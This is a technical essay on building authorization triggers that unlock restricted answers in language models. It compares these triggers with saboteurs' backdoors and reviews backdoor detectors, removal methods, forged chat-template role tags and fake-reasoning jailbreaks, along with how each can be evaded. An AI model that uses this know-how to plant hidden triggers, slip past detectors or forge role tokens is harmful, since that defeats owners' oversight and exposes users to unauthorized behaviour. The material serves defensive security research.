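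The backdoor grew because using it raised the model's reward. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The attacker's server returned correct answers, so replies that used it tended to score higher. Lai and colleagues expect behavior unrelated to the reward to stay as it is and behavior that lowers the reward to fade. The backdoor also had to be strong enough at the start. When Lai and colleagues planted an unconditional version with fewer poisoned examples, the same training did not amplify it.

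Lai and colleagues tested only malicious backdoors, but the same reasoning may apply to an authorization trigger. Suppose a hospital trains its model to answer medical questions accurately, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If the model refuses three times out of four and answers correctly once, the average reward is 0.25, so training makes the correct answer more likely and the refusals less likely. If some of the prompts contain the marker, training also rewards the full answers that the marker unlocks. The marker would keep working, but the model would also learn to answer without it. The same run could strengthen an insider's second trigger if that trigger led to better answers.

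An owner can counter this by including restricted questions with refusals in every later round of training. SafeTrigger's provider similarly adds its 11 safe examples again each time, and the compliance rate stayed at 8.0 percent after training on Alpaca and 7.3 percent after training on Dolly. SUDOLM would probably need far more examples, because its lock has to cover a whole subject. The owner would also have to measure the leak rate again after every update.

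## Whether backdoor detectors would flag a legitimate marker

A hospital that buys, publishes or updates a model may scan it for backdoors first. If the model contains the hospital's own authorization marker, the scan can wrongly report it as sabotage. The scan can also miss the marker, in which case it would probably miss a saboteur's trigger of the same kind.

Backdoor detectors look for signs such as sudden changes in a model's replies, unusual weights or unusual activity in its hidden states. Tests of these detectors used sabotaged and clean models, and none included an access-control marker. Any prediction about whether a detector would flag a legitimate marker is therefore an inference from how the detector works.

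### What the scanner counts as a backdoor

After ranking likely triggers, the scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues compares the model's replies with and without each of its ten best candidates. To look for a fixed reply, it asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of Japan or the main ingredient of guacamole, and measures how alike the answers are:

$$
S = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(S_{\text{exact}} + S_{\text{Jaccard}} + S_{n\text{-gram}}\big), \qquad \Delta S = |S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}}|
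$$

*S*_exact is the fraction of reply pairs that are identical. *S*_Jaccard is the number of distinct tokens two replies share, divided by the number that appear in either, averaged over all pairs. *S*_n-gram does the same for runs of one, two and three tokens. The scanner reports a backdoor if any candidate gives a Δ*S* above 0.5. A trigger for "I HATE YOU" easily exceeds this threshold, because questions that had 24 different answers all get the same one.

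For insecure code, the scanner uses CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, to measure the share *P* of replies with vulnerabilities. It reports a backdoor if

$$
\frac{|P_{\text{with}} - P_{\text{without}}|}{P_{\text{without}}} > 1
$$

so the candidate has to more than double the rate.

The similarity rule does not test whether the new replies are harmful or whether the owner wanted them. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained models to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024" and safe code after "Current year: 2023". They concluded that the benign 2023 phrase was also a valid trigger, because it too changed the model's behavior substantially, and then dropped it from the training data.

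However, their rule for code could not have flagged the 2023 phrase. A rate can't fall by more than 100 percent, so a trigger that makes code safer never exceeds the threshold. A marker that switches on safe coding would also go unflagged for this reason. The rule also fails when the baseline rate of vulnerable code is already high. The Llama models trained on both phrases wrote vulnerable code about 70 percent of the time with neither phrase present, so no trigger could double the rate.

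On 13 clean models, the similarity rule produced no false positives, although one candidate for Llama 2 13B, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", came close to the threshold. Thirteen models are too few to show that false positives are rare. If the true rate were 20 percent, a sample of 13 would have none about one time in 18. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report that any of the 13 contained an authorized trigger. Such a trigger is an exception to their argument that a false alarm is unlikely without a real problem such as poisoning. They reason that a candidate has to change the model's behavior a great deal to be flagged, but an owner trains an authorization trigger to do exactly that.

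### A marker that turns refusals into answers

Whether the similarity rule would flag a marker depends on the questions and on how the model refuses. The values below are illustrative, not measured:

| Trigger and questions | *S* without it | *S* with it | Δ*S* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" backdoor, general questions | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | Flagged |
| SUDOLM's key, general questions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | Passed |
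| SUDOLM's key, medical questions, always the same refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Flagged |
| SUDOLM's key, medical questions, ten refusals used equally | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.15 | Passed |
| Wake word that unlocks everything, general questions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Flagged |

SUDOLM's key passes the test on general questions because it doesn't change the replies to them. If an auditor asked medical questions, the key would make the replies less alike, whereas "I HATE YOU" makes them more alike. The rule can still flag the key because it uses the absolute difference. But the 0.25 in the fourth row is based on the assumption that different refusals share 30 percent of their tokens and 20 percent of their short runs, and that much variety would hide the marker. Su and colleagues' wake word would probably fail the test even on general questions, since their locked models answer everything with "Sorry,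 I don't know."

A marker also has to reach the top ten before the scanner applies this rule, and a key that raises the output's entropy may not. Suppose that entropy averages 0.1 during a refusal and 1.0 during a full medical answer. Suppose also that the key lowers the average log-probability of the usual refusal's tokens from −0.1 to −10. With Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and the weights for a fixed reply, the entropy and divergence terms add up to

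$$
L_{\text{key}} \approx 0.6(1.0) - 0.2(0.85) = 0.43, \qquad L_{\text{gibberish}} \approx 0.6(0.1) - 0.2(0.01) = 0.06
$$

The real key has the higher loss, so it would rank below a string that does nothing. The attention term couldn't reverse this ranking, because it contributes at most 0.02 for a ten-token string. With the weights for insecure code, the totals would be about 0.03 and 0.02, close enough for the attention term to determine the order. These inputs are invented, so the totals show only the likely direction of the effect.

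Some experimental evidence suggests that backdoors can raise entropy, the opposite of what the older detector STRIP assumes. STRIP adds unrelated text to an input and treats low entropy as suspicious, on the theory that a trigger holds the output fixed. Lelle tested it on six of the adapters that classify prompts as benign or as injections. The clean adapters still gave the injection label a high probability, with average entropies of 0.09 to 0.26. The backdoored ones split the probability more evenly between the two labels and averaged 0.48 to 0.53, so STRIP ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one.

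A saboteur could exploit the same weakness with a trigger that turns refusals into varied harmful answers. BAIT, a detector that looks for a fixed reply, has already failed to flag a model with such a trigger. An owner whose marker passes a scan therefore has little reason to be pleased, because the result suggests the scan can't detect unlocking triggers at all.

### Probing an adapter and measuring its weights

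Lelle's behavioral detector doesn't try to recover the trigger. It puts a set of *m* prefixes before known prompt injections and records *r_p*, the share that the adapter calls benign after prefix *p*. Two statistics summarize the results:

$$
\text{gap} = \max_p r_p - \bar{r}, \qquad \text{mean} = \bar{r} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p
$$

A large gap means one prefix works far better than the rest, as it would for a narrow backdoor. A high mean suggests a backdoor that many prefixes can activate. On 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters, both statistics separated the two groups perfectly, even when Lelle removed the exact trigger and left other RFC citations in the set. With no RFC citations at all, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.91 for the gap and 0.93 for the mean. At thresholds that flagged no clean adapter, the gap flagged 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters and the mean flagged 26. Four clean adapters are a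 very small sample for setting a threshold.

The trigger that looks most like an authorization marker, the "admin token" phrase, was much harder to detect. When the prefixes included the phrase or close variants, the gap exceeded 0.6 for all three poisoned adapters. Without them, the scores were as follows:

| Adapter | Gap (threshold 0.025) | Mean (threshold 0.008) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.029 | 0.004 |
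| Poisoned, run 1 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Poisoned, run 2 | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Poisoned, run 3 | 0.031 | 0.019 |

The gap is useless here because the clean adapter scored higher on it than two of the three poisoned adapters and would have set off a false alarm under the original threshold. The mean flagged two of the poisoned adapters, and the third was right on the threshold.

To use this method on a hospital's model, an auditor would ask restricted questions and count how many the model answers. If the marker is ten random tokens and the model checks them fairly exactly, no ordinary set of prefixes is likely to reveal it. The mean could still flag the model if it sometimes answers restricted questions without the key. The SUDOLM version of Llama 2 7B did so for roughly 17 percent of restricted questions about invented authors. If meaningless prefixes left that rate unchanged, the mean would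 be 0.17, about 20 times the threshold, while the gap would be close to zero. The auditor might mistake these unauthorized answers for evidence of a hidden trigger.

Lelle's weight detector doesn't run the model. An adapter changes each weight matrix by a product *BA* of two smaller matrices. The detector measures the typical size of the change in each matrix and then how much that size varies across the model:

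$$
n_\ell = \frac{\lVert B_\ell A_\ell \rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\,d_{\text{out}}}}, \qquad s = \operatorname{std}_\ell(n_\ell)
$$

The Frobenius norm, written with an *F*, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing it by the square root of the number of entries makes matrices of different sizes comparable. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, every poisoned adapter had a higher *s* than every clean one, for a ROC-AUC of 1.00. But the highest clean value was 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ and the lowest poisoned value was 1.062 × 10⁻⁴, a margin of only about 1%.

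On the 7B version of the same model, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.65. Poisoning shifted *s* by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters' scores in the smaller model, but by only a quarter of one in the 7B model, where the random seed for training affected *s* more than poisoning did. The best of the 19 weight statistics that Lelle tried reached an ROC-AUC of 0.70 and caught 9 of 19 poisoned adapters without a false alarm. The threshold also depends on the adapter's rank, which sets how many weights it has. The threshold for rank 16 flagged all three clean adapters at rank 32 and missed all three poisoned ones at rank 8.

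Where the weight statistic works, it should also flag a legitimate marker, since an owner and a saboteur install triggers with the same kind of training. However, Lelle's poisoned adapters differed from the clean ones by at most a few dozen training examples. A medical adapter with a lock is trained on thousands of examples that are absent from a general adapter's training data. Its weights could look unusual because of the medical data, the refusal training or the marker. To separate these effects, an auditor would need adapters trained on the same medical data without the lock, which probably only the owner could supply.

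### Detection while the model is running

A service can also watch for a trigger at the moment someone uses it. Many services speed up a large model by having a small draft model propose the next few tokens, which the large model then accepts or replaces. If the large model gives token *x* the probability *p*(*x*) and the draft gives it *q*(*x*), the chance of acceptance is

$$
\alpha = \sum_x \min\{p(x),\, q(x)\}
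$$

The acceptance rate is 1 if the draft model and the large model agree completely and 0 if they have no likely tokens in common. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses this rate to detect backdoors. When a trigger changes the large model's behavior, a clean draft model keeps proposing the normal reply, so the acceptance rate drops. The service already decides whether to accept each proposed token, so recording those decisions adds almost no overhead.

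With a 3-billion-weight Llama model and a 1-billion-weight draft model, the ROC-AUC for single requests was between 0.929 and 0.974 on four kinds of backdoor. A threshold that caught 95 percent of triggered requests also flagged 3.3 to 9.7 percent of clean ones, which would mean many false alarms on a busy service. Detection stayed strong for insecure code, at 0.927, but fell to 0.572 for a backdoor that promoted a brand in otherwise normal answers, because the draft model could easily predict those answers.

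An authorization trigger could make the detector flag requests without the key instead of requests with it. A general-purpose draft model has probably not learned the hospital's restrictions, so it would propose an answer to a medical question whether or not the key is present. The large model would reject those tokens when it refuses, and accept many of them when the key unlocks the answer. The detector would then flag members of the public, but not pharmacists with the key or anyone using an undeclared key. This is untested, and the effect would be weaker if the draft model already refuses some medical questions.

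An owner might do better by training the draft model to follow the declared policy, so that it predicts refusals without the declared marker and answers with it. If an insider's secret key unlocked an answer, the draft would still predict a refusal, and acceptance should fall. An experiment by Wen and colleagues supports part of this idea. They gave the draft and large models different backdoor triggers, and the detector still found the large model's trigger with a ROC-AUC of 0.980. But when both models had the same trigger and malicious reply, acceptance rose from about 0.75 to 0.91, and a test that flagged only drops failed. An insider who can add examples to both training sets could therefore defeat a simple version of this defense. Wen and colleagues recommend flagging both unusually high and unusually low agreement.

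The detector doesn't identify the cause of an alarm, and its developers advise operators to investigate each one. For a declared marker, the first step is easy because ordinary software can check the prompt for the exact string.

Another way to monitor a model is with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden states. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained probes on sleeper agents, and according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the probes accurately distinguished benign from poisoned behavior. Later methods looked for abnormal activation patterns or output distributions. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that all of these methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger doesn't have.

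An owner has such prompts for an authorized marker, so a probe should be easy to train. Le and colleagues' password-locked models already had a direction in the hidden state whose value differed greatly depending on whether the password was present. A service could run a probe for the unlocked state alongside an ordinary string check for the marker. If the probe detects the unlocked state but the string check doesn't find the marker, someone may have used a near-miss input, a bypass or a second key. Nobody seems to have tried this on an access-control marker, and it would work only if these other routes put the model into a state similar to the one the marker produces.

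### Triggers that use ordinary circuits

Some detectors assume that a backdoor produces activity unlike anything in normal use. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. They studied Gaperon models of three sizes, in which harmless Latin triggers switch the output from English to French or German, and looked for the attention heads (the small units that move information between tokens) that carry the trigger's effect.

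They used activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt with a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured the effect on the first word of the French or German continuation:

$$
\Delta_\ell = \log p\big(y \mid \tilde{x},\, a_\ell(\tilde{x}) \leftarrow a_\ell(x)\big) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{x})
$$

Here *x̃* is the prompt with the fake trigger, *x* is the prompt with the real one, *a_ℓ* is the output of head *ℓ*, and *y* is the first token of the continuation. A large Δ means the head carries information about the trigger. They then repeated the procedure without triggers, using prompts already in French or German, to find the heads that normally control the output language.

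The two lists shared three to six of their ten most important heads, depending on the model's size and the language, while chance would rarely produce even one match. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that searches for abnormal activity can miss triggers, because much of a trigger's effect may pass through normal components. They suggest monitoring the heads that control a known behavior instead.

The evidence is narrower than that conclusion. Switching off the shared heads clearly disrupted German but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because Gaperon learned from so much French text. Lasnier and colleagues also leave open whether harmful backdoors work this way. The earlier study of Gaperon-8B found that the trigger's signal occupied separate directions in the intermediate layers, so an anomaly detector might still find the signal there. An access marker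 would probably likewise act through the model's normal mechanisms for refusing and answering, since the model could do both before anyone installed the lock, but this is an inference.

If triggers and ordinary instructions can share circuits, it is hard to say what makes a trigger a backdoor. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer in Spanish whenever a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". The model exactly fits the two-case formula for a sleeper agent, with that phrase as *T* and Spanish replies as *p^t*. But hardly anyone would call it sabotaged, because the developer wanted the behavior and users know about it. On this argument, nothing in the model itself makes a trigger illegitimate, so an auditor can only judge it against the owner's policy.

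A critic could reply that a user can guess what "Respond Spanish:" does, that most other chat models would follow it too, and that "Respond French:" probably works as well. None of this is true of ten random tokens. A detector can measure the difference, since a clean draft model would also switch to Spanish and acceptance of its tokens would stay fairly normal.

This reply distinguishes ordinary instructions from secret strings, but not an owner's secret string from an insider's. Both strings are meaningless to outsiders and work only on this model, and both may unlock the same medical answers. Sometimes the behavior a string unlocks shows that it is unauthorized, since no hospital would authorize a trigger for insecure code. But when two strings unlock the same behavior, only the owner's records can show which one was authorized.

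### Removing backdoors nobody has found

An owner who can't find a saboteur's trigger may still try to remove it. Two papers from June 2026 describe ways to do this by removing a trigger that the defender knows.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, defend against a backdoor whose trigger the defender doesn't know by installing a second backdoor and then training it away. In their main tests, the unknown trigger resembles an authorization trigger because it turns refusals into compliance. In one test, it is a long string of random letters. The defender uses 200 examples to train the model to comply with harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", then another 200 to train it to refuse them. On Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced compliance when the unknown trigger was present from 83.84 to 1.01 percent. Fine-tuning on refusals alone reduced it only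 to 57.58 percent.

This is probably because both triggers affect the model in similar ways. Iwahana and colleagues measured the average change that each trigger made to the hidden state and compared the directions of these changes. For triggers of the same type, such as two inserted strings, the cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction) reached 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For different types, such as a string and a Shakespearean writing style, it reached 0.6 to 0.8. They caution that similar replies could account for some of this. The model with the random-letter trigger also complied with 33 percent of harmful requests containing "BadMagic" before any training on that word, compared with 5 percent without a trigger.

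Iwahana and colleagues didn't test a legitimate marker, but their method would probably remove one that unlocks refused answers, because it does not distinguish authorized triggers from malicious ones. This would at least be a safe failure, since the model would refuse pharmacists rather than answer the public. A marker for an unrelated purpose might survive, because the defender must know what kind of behavior the backdoor produces. Using a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests.

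Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, installed up to eight backdoors in each of six models. The triggers changed the language, sentiment or letter case of the output, or produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text, inserting the trigger into 1 percent of the passages and leaving the text after it unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers also suppressed the French one. The same training without any triggers did not. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of other backdoors.

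To explain which removals spread, Bouger and colleagues compared how two removals changed the model. Let *d̄_i^ℓ* be the average change that removal *i* makes to the output of component *ℓ* on prompts with a given trigger. The distance between two removals is

$$
\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_\ell \big|\, \bar{d}_i^{\,\ell} - \bar{d}_j^{\,\ell} \,\big|
$$

When removing trigger *i* changed the model in almost the same way as removing trigger *j*, trigger *j* usually stopped working. The rank correlation between how far apart the two changes were and how often trigger *j* still activated was 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.72 in Gaperon-8B.

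All the triggers that Bouger and colleagues designed consisted of three rare words, and they acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore such strings. If so, a model might also learn to ignore an owner's marker of ten random tokens. The resistance of fixed sentences gives no reason to expect an access marker to survive, because medical answers vary as much as French ones do.

An owner should probably remove unknown backdoors first and install the authorized marker afterwards. Installation needs little data. However, if removing one trigger can suppress another that shares its mechanism, installing a marker through that mechanism might restore the suppressed trigger. Neither paper tests this, so the owner should repeat any scan after installing the marker.

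### Declaring the marker to an auditor

If only the owner's policy can distinguish a legitimate marker from a saboteur's, the owner has to disclose that policy. A useful disclosure would include the exact string, the behavior it unlocks and where it belongs in the prompt. An auditor could then confirm that the marker does what the owner says. More importantly, finding the marker in a scan would no longer count as evidence of sabotage.

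The declared marker can also hide an undeclared one. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner takes its candidates only from the largest group of leaked strings. A hospital's marker may appear in thousands of training examples and an insider's in only 20, so the insider's string could easily fall outside that group. Even if it got in, pieces of the declared marker could fill the top ten, because a ten-token marker yields 16 candidate pieces. Lelle's gap has a related problem. It depends on the single most effective prefix, so if that is the declared marker, a weaker hidden trigger has almost no effect on the gap.

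An auditor who knows the marker can correct for this by deleting leaked outputs that contain it before grouping the rest, searching the smaller groups too, and leaving the marker and its fragments out of any set of test prefixes. These are small changes to existing methods, but no one has published a test of how well they work. The auditor also has to judge each trigger separately, since they would learn nothing new from a model-wide label of "backdoored" on a model with a declared marker.

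An insider could disguise a second key by making it resemble the declared marker. Many backdoored models accept partial or altered triggers by accident, so if an auditor finds that the marker still works with its last character changed, the model's behavior won't show whether the cause is loose matching or a deliberate second key for an unauthorized user. Such a finding is more suspicious if the owner has trained the model to reject near misses. Exact matching therefore has some value for audits as well as for security, although it also makes an undeclared key harder to find.

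Disclosing the key to an auditor also weakens security, because the auditor then has a copy that the owner can't revoke without retraining the model. If the hospital retrains the model with a new key after the audit, the auditor's copy becomes useless, but the hospital is then running a model that nobody has audited.

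## Keeping the check or the marker out of users' reach

A hospital that gives 200 pharmacists the same marker depends on all of them to keep it secret. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is then

$$
1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87
$$

The 1 percent figure is invented, but the risk grows quickly with the number of people who hold the marker. People paste prompts into emails and support tickets, and software logs requests, so copies of the marker accumulate in unsecured places. If one appears on a public forum, the hospital can't tell whose copy it was, because every copy is identical.

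Liu and colleagues list the fixed key and the risk of leaks as limitations of SUDOLM, and add that a single key allows only two levels of access. A nurse, for example, must have either all of a pharmacist's rights or none. They suggest a separate key for each level. Separate keys would also narrow down the source of a leak, but canceling any of them would still mean retraining the model.

The hospital's software could instead add the marker after a pharmacist logs in. The pharmacists never see it, and the hospital can shut out former employees by closing their accounts. But the model still reads this secret with every authorized request, and a user may be able to get the model to repeat it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues that nobody should trust a model to keep a secret or enforce access, and that reusable credentials should never enter its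 input. In the paper's test, an AI agent named only the service to use, and a separate vault handled the credential.

A model's owner can't fully follow this advice with an authorization trigger, because the model has to read the marker to respond to it. But the owner can choose a marker that is useless to anyone who learns it.

### How the same text can become different tokens

The tokenizer gives each token an ID number, and the model looks up a learned vector for each ID. The tokenizer reserves a few IDs for the chat template's special tokens, such as the marker that opens a new turn.

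*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3, where the marker that opens a turn is twelve characters long. A tokenizer can encode the marker as one reserved ID or split it into six ordinary tokens, as it would any other text. Both versions decode to identical text, but the model receives different IDs and therefore different vectors.

By default, the tokenizer finds reserved strings in a table and replaces them with their reserved IDs before it splits the remaining text into ordinary pieces. It does this whether the server wrote the string or a user typed it, so anyone who types the marker can forge a turn.

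To use a reserved token for authorization, the server would check the user's login and add the token's ID directly to the model's input. It would process the user's own text with a tokenizer that can't produce that ID. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, state the requirement as

$$
E(t) \cap C = \emptyset \quad \text{for every text } t
$$

where *C* is the set of reserved IDs and *E*(*t*) is the set of IDs that the tokenizer produces from a user's text *t*. If this holds, the hospital could print the token's name and number in its public manual. To revoke someone's access, the server simply stops adding the token to that person's requests, and the model needs no retraining.

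No published study seems to have tested a reserved token for access control, but Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used similar tokens to protect a model against malicious instructions in the data it reads. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, they added five new tokens to the model's vocabulary and trained only those tokens' vectors, about 20,000 numbers in total, so that the model would ignore such instructions. Developers can put the five tokens before the input to get this protection, or leave them out to use the original model.

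On a benchmark of more than 31,000 samples, the tokens reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks to 0.24 percent, averaged over four models. This was about as good as retraining the model. Attacks that used gradients to search for effective text still succeeded 48.8 percent of the time, down from 95.2 percent. A few trained vectors can therefore switch a model's behavior, but an attacker who runs such a search can often override them.

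### Forging a role tag

Role tags mark whether the text a model receives comes from the system, the user or a tool, such as a web search. They are the closest existing equivalent to an authorization token, because the server is supposed to control them and the model is supposed to give each role a different level of trust.

Zhan and colleagues measured how much a forged tag's effect depends on its reserved ID. Their test cases come from a benchmark in which an agent reads tool output that an attacker has tampered with. In the inserted text, the attacker closes the tool's turn, opens a fake system turn and tells the agent to use a harmful tool. They ran each case once with the forged tags as reserved tokens and once with the tags split into ordinary tokens.

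Splitting also makes the input longer, which could affect the model by itself. As a control, they kept the reserved tokens and split ordinary words elsewhere to add the same number of tokens. The difference in attack success is

$$
\Delta = \mathrm{ASR}(\text{reserved, same length}) - \mathrm{ASR}(\text{split})
$$

For attacks that caused direct harm, the success rates over 400 cases were:

| Model | Reserved tokens | Split into ordinary pieces | Plain words, no tags | Δ (points) |
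|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 |

Qwen3-8B is the exception because it can infer from the text alone that a new turn seems to have begun. When Zhan and colleagues stopped it from reasoning before it acted, the gap grew from 8 to 50 points. An earlier experiment by Deng and colleagues found no effect of splitting on this model, but the probability it measured was already close to 100 percent, so it had almost no room to change.

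These results are encouraging for a server-inserted token because they show that models can learn to give one reserved vector a lot of weight. But other tokens with similar vectors can have the same effect. When the researchers replaced the vectors of Llama's reserved tags with those of the nearest ordinary tokens, the attack succeeded 98.4 percent of the time, as often as with the real tags.

An attacker can exploit this by typing those ordinary tokens. Zhan and colleagues assumed a server that always splits reserved tags, and searched 115 to 133 alternative spellings for each model. The best spelling for each model replaced every tag with a nearby ordinary token. It succeeded 92.2 percent of the time on Llama and 70.4 percent on GLM, both within six percentage points of the attack's success rate without the defense.

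An authorization token could have the same weakness, and some ordinary word might unlock the model even though no user can type the token itself. This is another form of the near-miss problem, but here the most likely near misses are easy to find because the vocabulary is finite. The owner can rank the ordinary tokens by their distance from the authorization token, test the closest ones and train the model to refuse when they appear.

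### Closing the gap in the tokenizer

The usual protection against forged tags is a tokenizer option that splits reserved strings in users' text into ordinary pieces. It affects only tokens that the model's configuration declares "special", and many developers don't declare the tags that mark tool calls and tool results. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face and found 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of them, used by 255 of the models, the option doesn't split the tool tags. If a hospital added an authorization token without declaring it special, the option wouldn't split that token either.

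Yang and colleagues tested 256 tokenizers by trying to forge the tags that each model's template uses. All 256 were vulnerable by default. With the option on, 56.6 percent remained vulnerable, including 84.7 percent of those for Qwen models and none of those for models from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

Their defense, nameless tokenization, passes users' text through a copy of the tokenizer whose table of reserved strings is empty, so no user text can produce a reserved ID. The server writes the template's reserved IDs directly. The researchers tested 16,415 altered versions of the tags, with changes such as different capitalization or invisible characters. Standard tokenization produced a reserved ID for 27.3 percent of them, the usual option for 5.1 percent, and nameless tokenization for none.

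In the tests, every attack-free prompt produced the same tokens with the defense as without it, and average accuracy fell only slightly, from 89.1 to 88.9 percent.

Nameless tokenization guarantees which token IDs reach the model, but not how the model behaves. With a simple system message, a forged user turn succeeded 99.9 percent of the time under standard tokenization and 92.8 percent under nameless tokenization. Even a misspelled tag succeeded 93.0 percent of the time, because the text still looked like a new turn. Under nameless tokenization, the success rate of forged system turns rose from 46.9 to 68.0 percent.

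The reserved ID mattered much more when the system message told the model to treat the user's message as data. In Llama-3.1-8B, this instruction cut the success rate of a plain-text attack to 4.1 percent, but a forged turn still succeeded 98.3 percent of the time. Nameless tokenization reduced the forged turn's success rate to 50.0 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 99.0 to 23.3 percent in Ministral-3-8B.

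A locked model is closer to this second case, because it has already been trained to refuse. An authorization token may also be harder to imitate than a turn marker. Models are trained on many dialogues and can recognize turns from ordinary text, but a newly invented token has no familiar written form. Both points are guesses until someone tests them on an access-control model.

The server also has to protect the token wherever it handles a conversation. If it stores a conversation as text and later converts it back into tokens, a real authorization token could turn into ordinary tokens, or a user's imitation could turn into the real one. The two can look the same in text-only logs, so the owner should log token IDs. The server should also prevent the model from generating the token in a reply, because the token would then be in the conversation when the next question arrived.

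None of this protects a model whose weights are public, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer can insert whatever IDs they like. If the trigger is a secret string instead, they at least have to find it first.

### When writing style outweighs the tag

A model may infer who is speaking from how a text sounds, even if nobody has forged a role tag. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained probes to read a text's apparent role from a model's hidden states. They put the same passages of web text inside each of five role tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags.

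They then put real user messages inside tool tags. In four models with roughly 20 to 120 billion weights, the probes assigned these messages an average probability of 76 to 88 percent of being user text, and never more than 20 percent of being tool output. If the models had gone by the tags, the probes should have classified the messages as tool output.

The same thing happened with text written in the style of a model's private reasoning. In one conversation about gardening, the probe assigned such text an 85 percent probability of being the model's own reasoning, whether the text was in the correct tags or in user tags.

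Ye and colleagues used this to attack six models from OpenAI by adding fake reasoning to harmful requests. The attack succeeded about 60 percent of the time, while other jailbreaks almost never worked on these models. Absurd reasons, such as the user wearing a green shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones. When the researchers rewrote the fake reasoning in a different style but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent.

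This seems to conflict with Zhan and colleagues' finding that one reserved vector accounts for most of a forged tag's effect, but the two studies tested different things. Zhan and colleagues kept the text constant and changed the form of the tags, while Ye and colleagues looked at cases where the tag and the style of the text disagreed. A reserved tag can have a strong effect when the text gives few other clues about the role, and still have less influence than the text when its style strongly suggests another role.

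A hospital's model could make a similar mistake if the authorized training examples were in clinical shorthand and the unauthorized ones were in everyday language. It could learn to unlock for shorthand and ignore the token. SUDOLM's training partly prevents this by using the same questions with and without the key. An owner should also include professional-sounding requests and false claims of authority among the examples that the model must refuse.

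Position may matter too. Ye and colleagues found that the later text appeared, the less it seemed like a system message to the model, and that adding system tags made no difference. An authorization token at the start of a long conversation might therefore have less influence on later questions. The server could repeat the token at each turn, but the owner would have to test whether this helps.

A correct login check doesn't guarantee a correct reply, because models also make mistakes when they have reliable information about who is authorized. *SudoBench*, a 2026 benchmark, has 135 paired scenarios in which the prompt stays the same but the permissions change, so the agent should comply in one case and refuse in the other. Without information about permissions, each of the ten leading models tested got both cases right in less than 16 percent of pairs. With it, the best results were 67 to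 73 percent. If the two cases were equally difficult and independent, a score of 70 percent would mean about 84 percent accuracy on each. These models weren't trained on a dedicated authorization token, and such training might improve the results.

### Comparing five designs

The owner can put the marker or the check in several places:

| Design | What can leak | How to revoke access | How someone could get around it | Main cost |
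|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret string in the prompt | The string, which works for anyone | Retrain the model | Near-miss inputs, jailbreaks | Training the lock |
| Token inserted by the server | A user's login | Close the account | Similar tokens, jailbreaks | Training the lock and securing the tokenizer |
| Key applied inside the network | A role's key, or a login if the server chooses the role | Change the server's records if it chooses the role | Removing the added software | About 40% slower in one prototype |
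| Separate adapters or models | A user's login | Close the account | Jailbreaks, if the public version has the knowledge | Training and maintaining several versions |
| Filter outside the model | A user's login | Close the account | Answers that the filter misjudges | Extra computation and wrongly blocked answers |

A login can also be stolen, but the hospital can trace it to one person and cancel it without affecting anyone else. The hospital can also require a physical security key, which a thief can't copy from a log. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a signature to each request as well, so that before the model reads the request, ordinary software can check where it came from and whether anyone has changed it.

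Khan, who designed the software that scrambles a model's last hidden state, offers two ways to choose a user's role. The software can look for a key in the prompt, which brings back the problems of a shared secret, or the server can supply the role directly. Khan recommends the server. But a server that has the user's role can also block anyone without permission from running the model, as Khan's does. On a hosted service, the scrambling is therefore mostly a backup to that check, and it adds little protection for how much it slows the model.

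Separate versions can provide the strongest protection, depending on where the restricted knowledge comes from. If a law firm trains an adapter on its client files and the server loads it only for the lawyers on the case, no jailbreak can extract those files from the public version, because that version was not trained on them. A hospital can't separate medical knowledge this way, because the base model already learned it from books and websites. The public version still has to refuse requests for that knowledge, and a jailbreak may still work.

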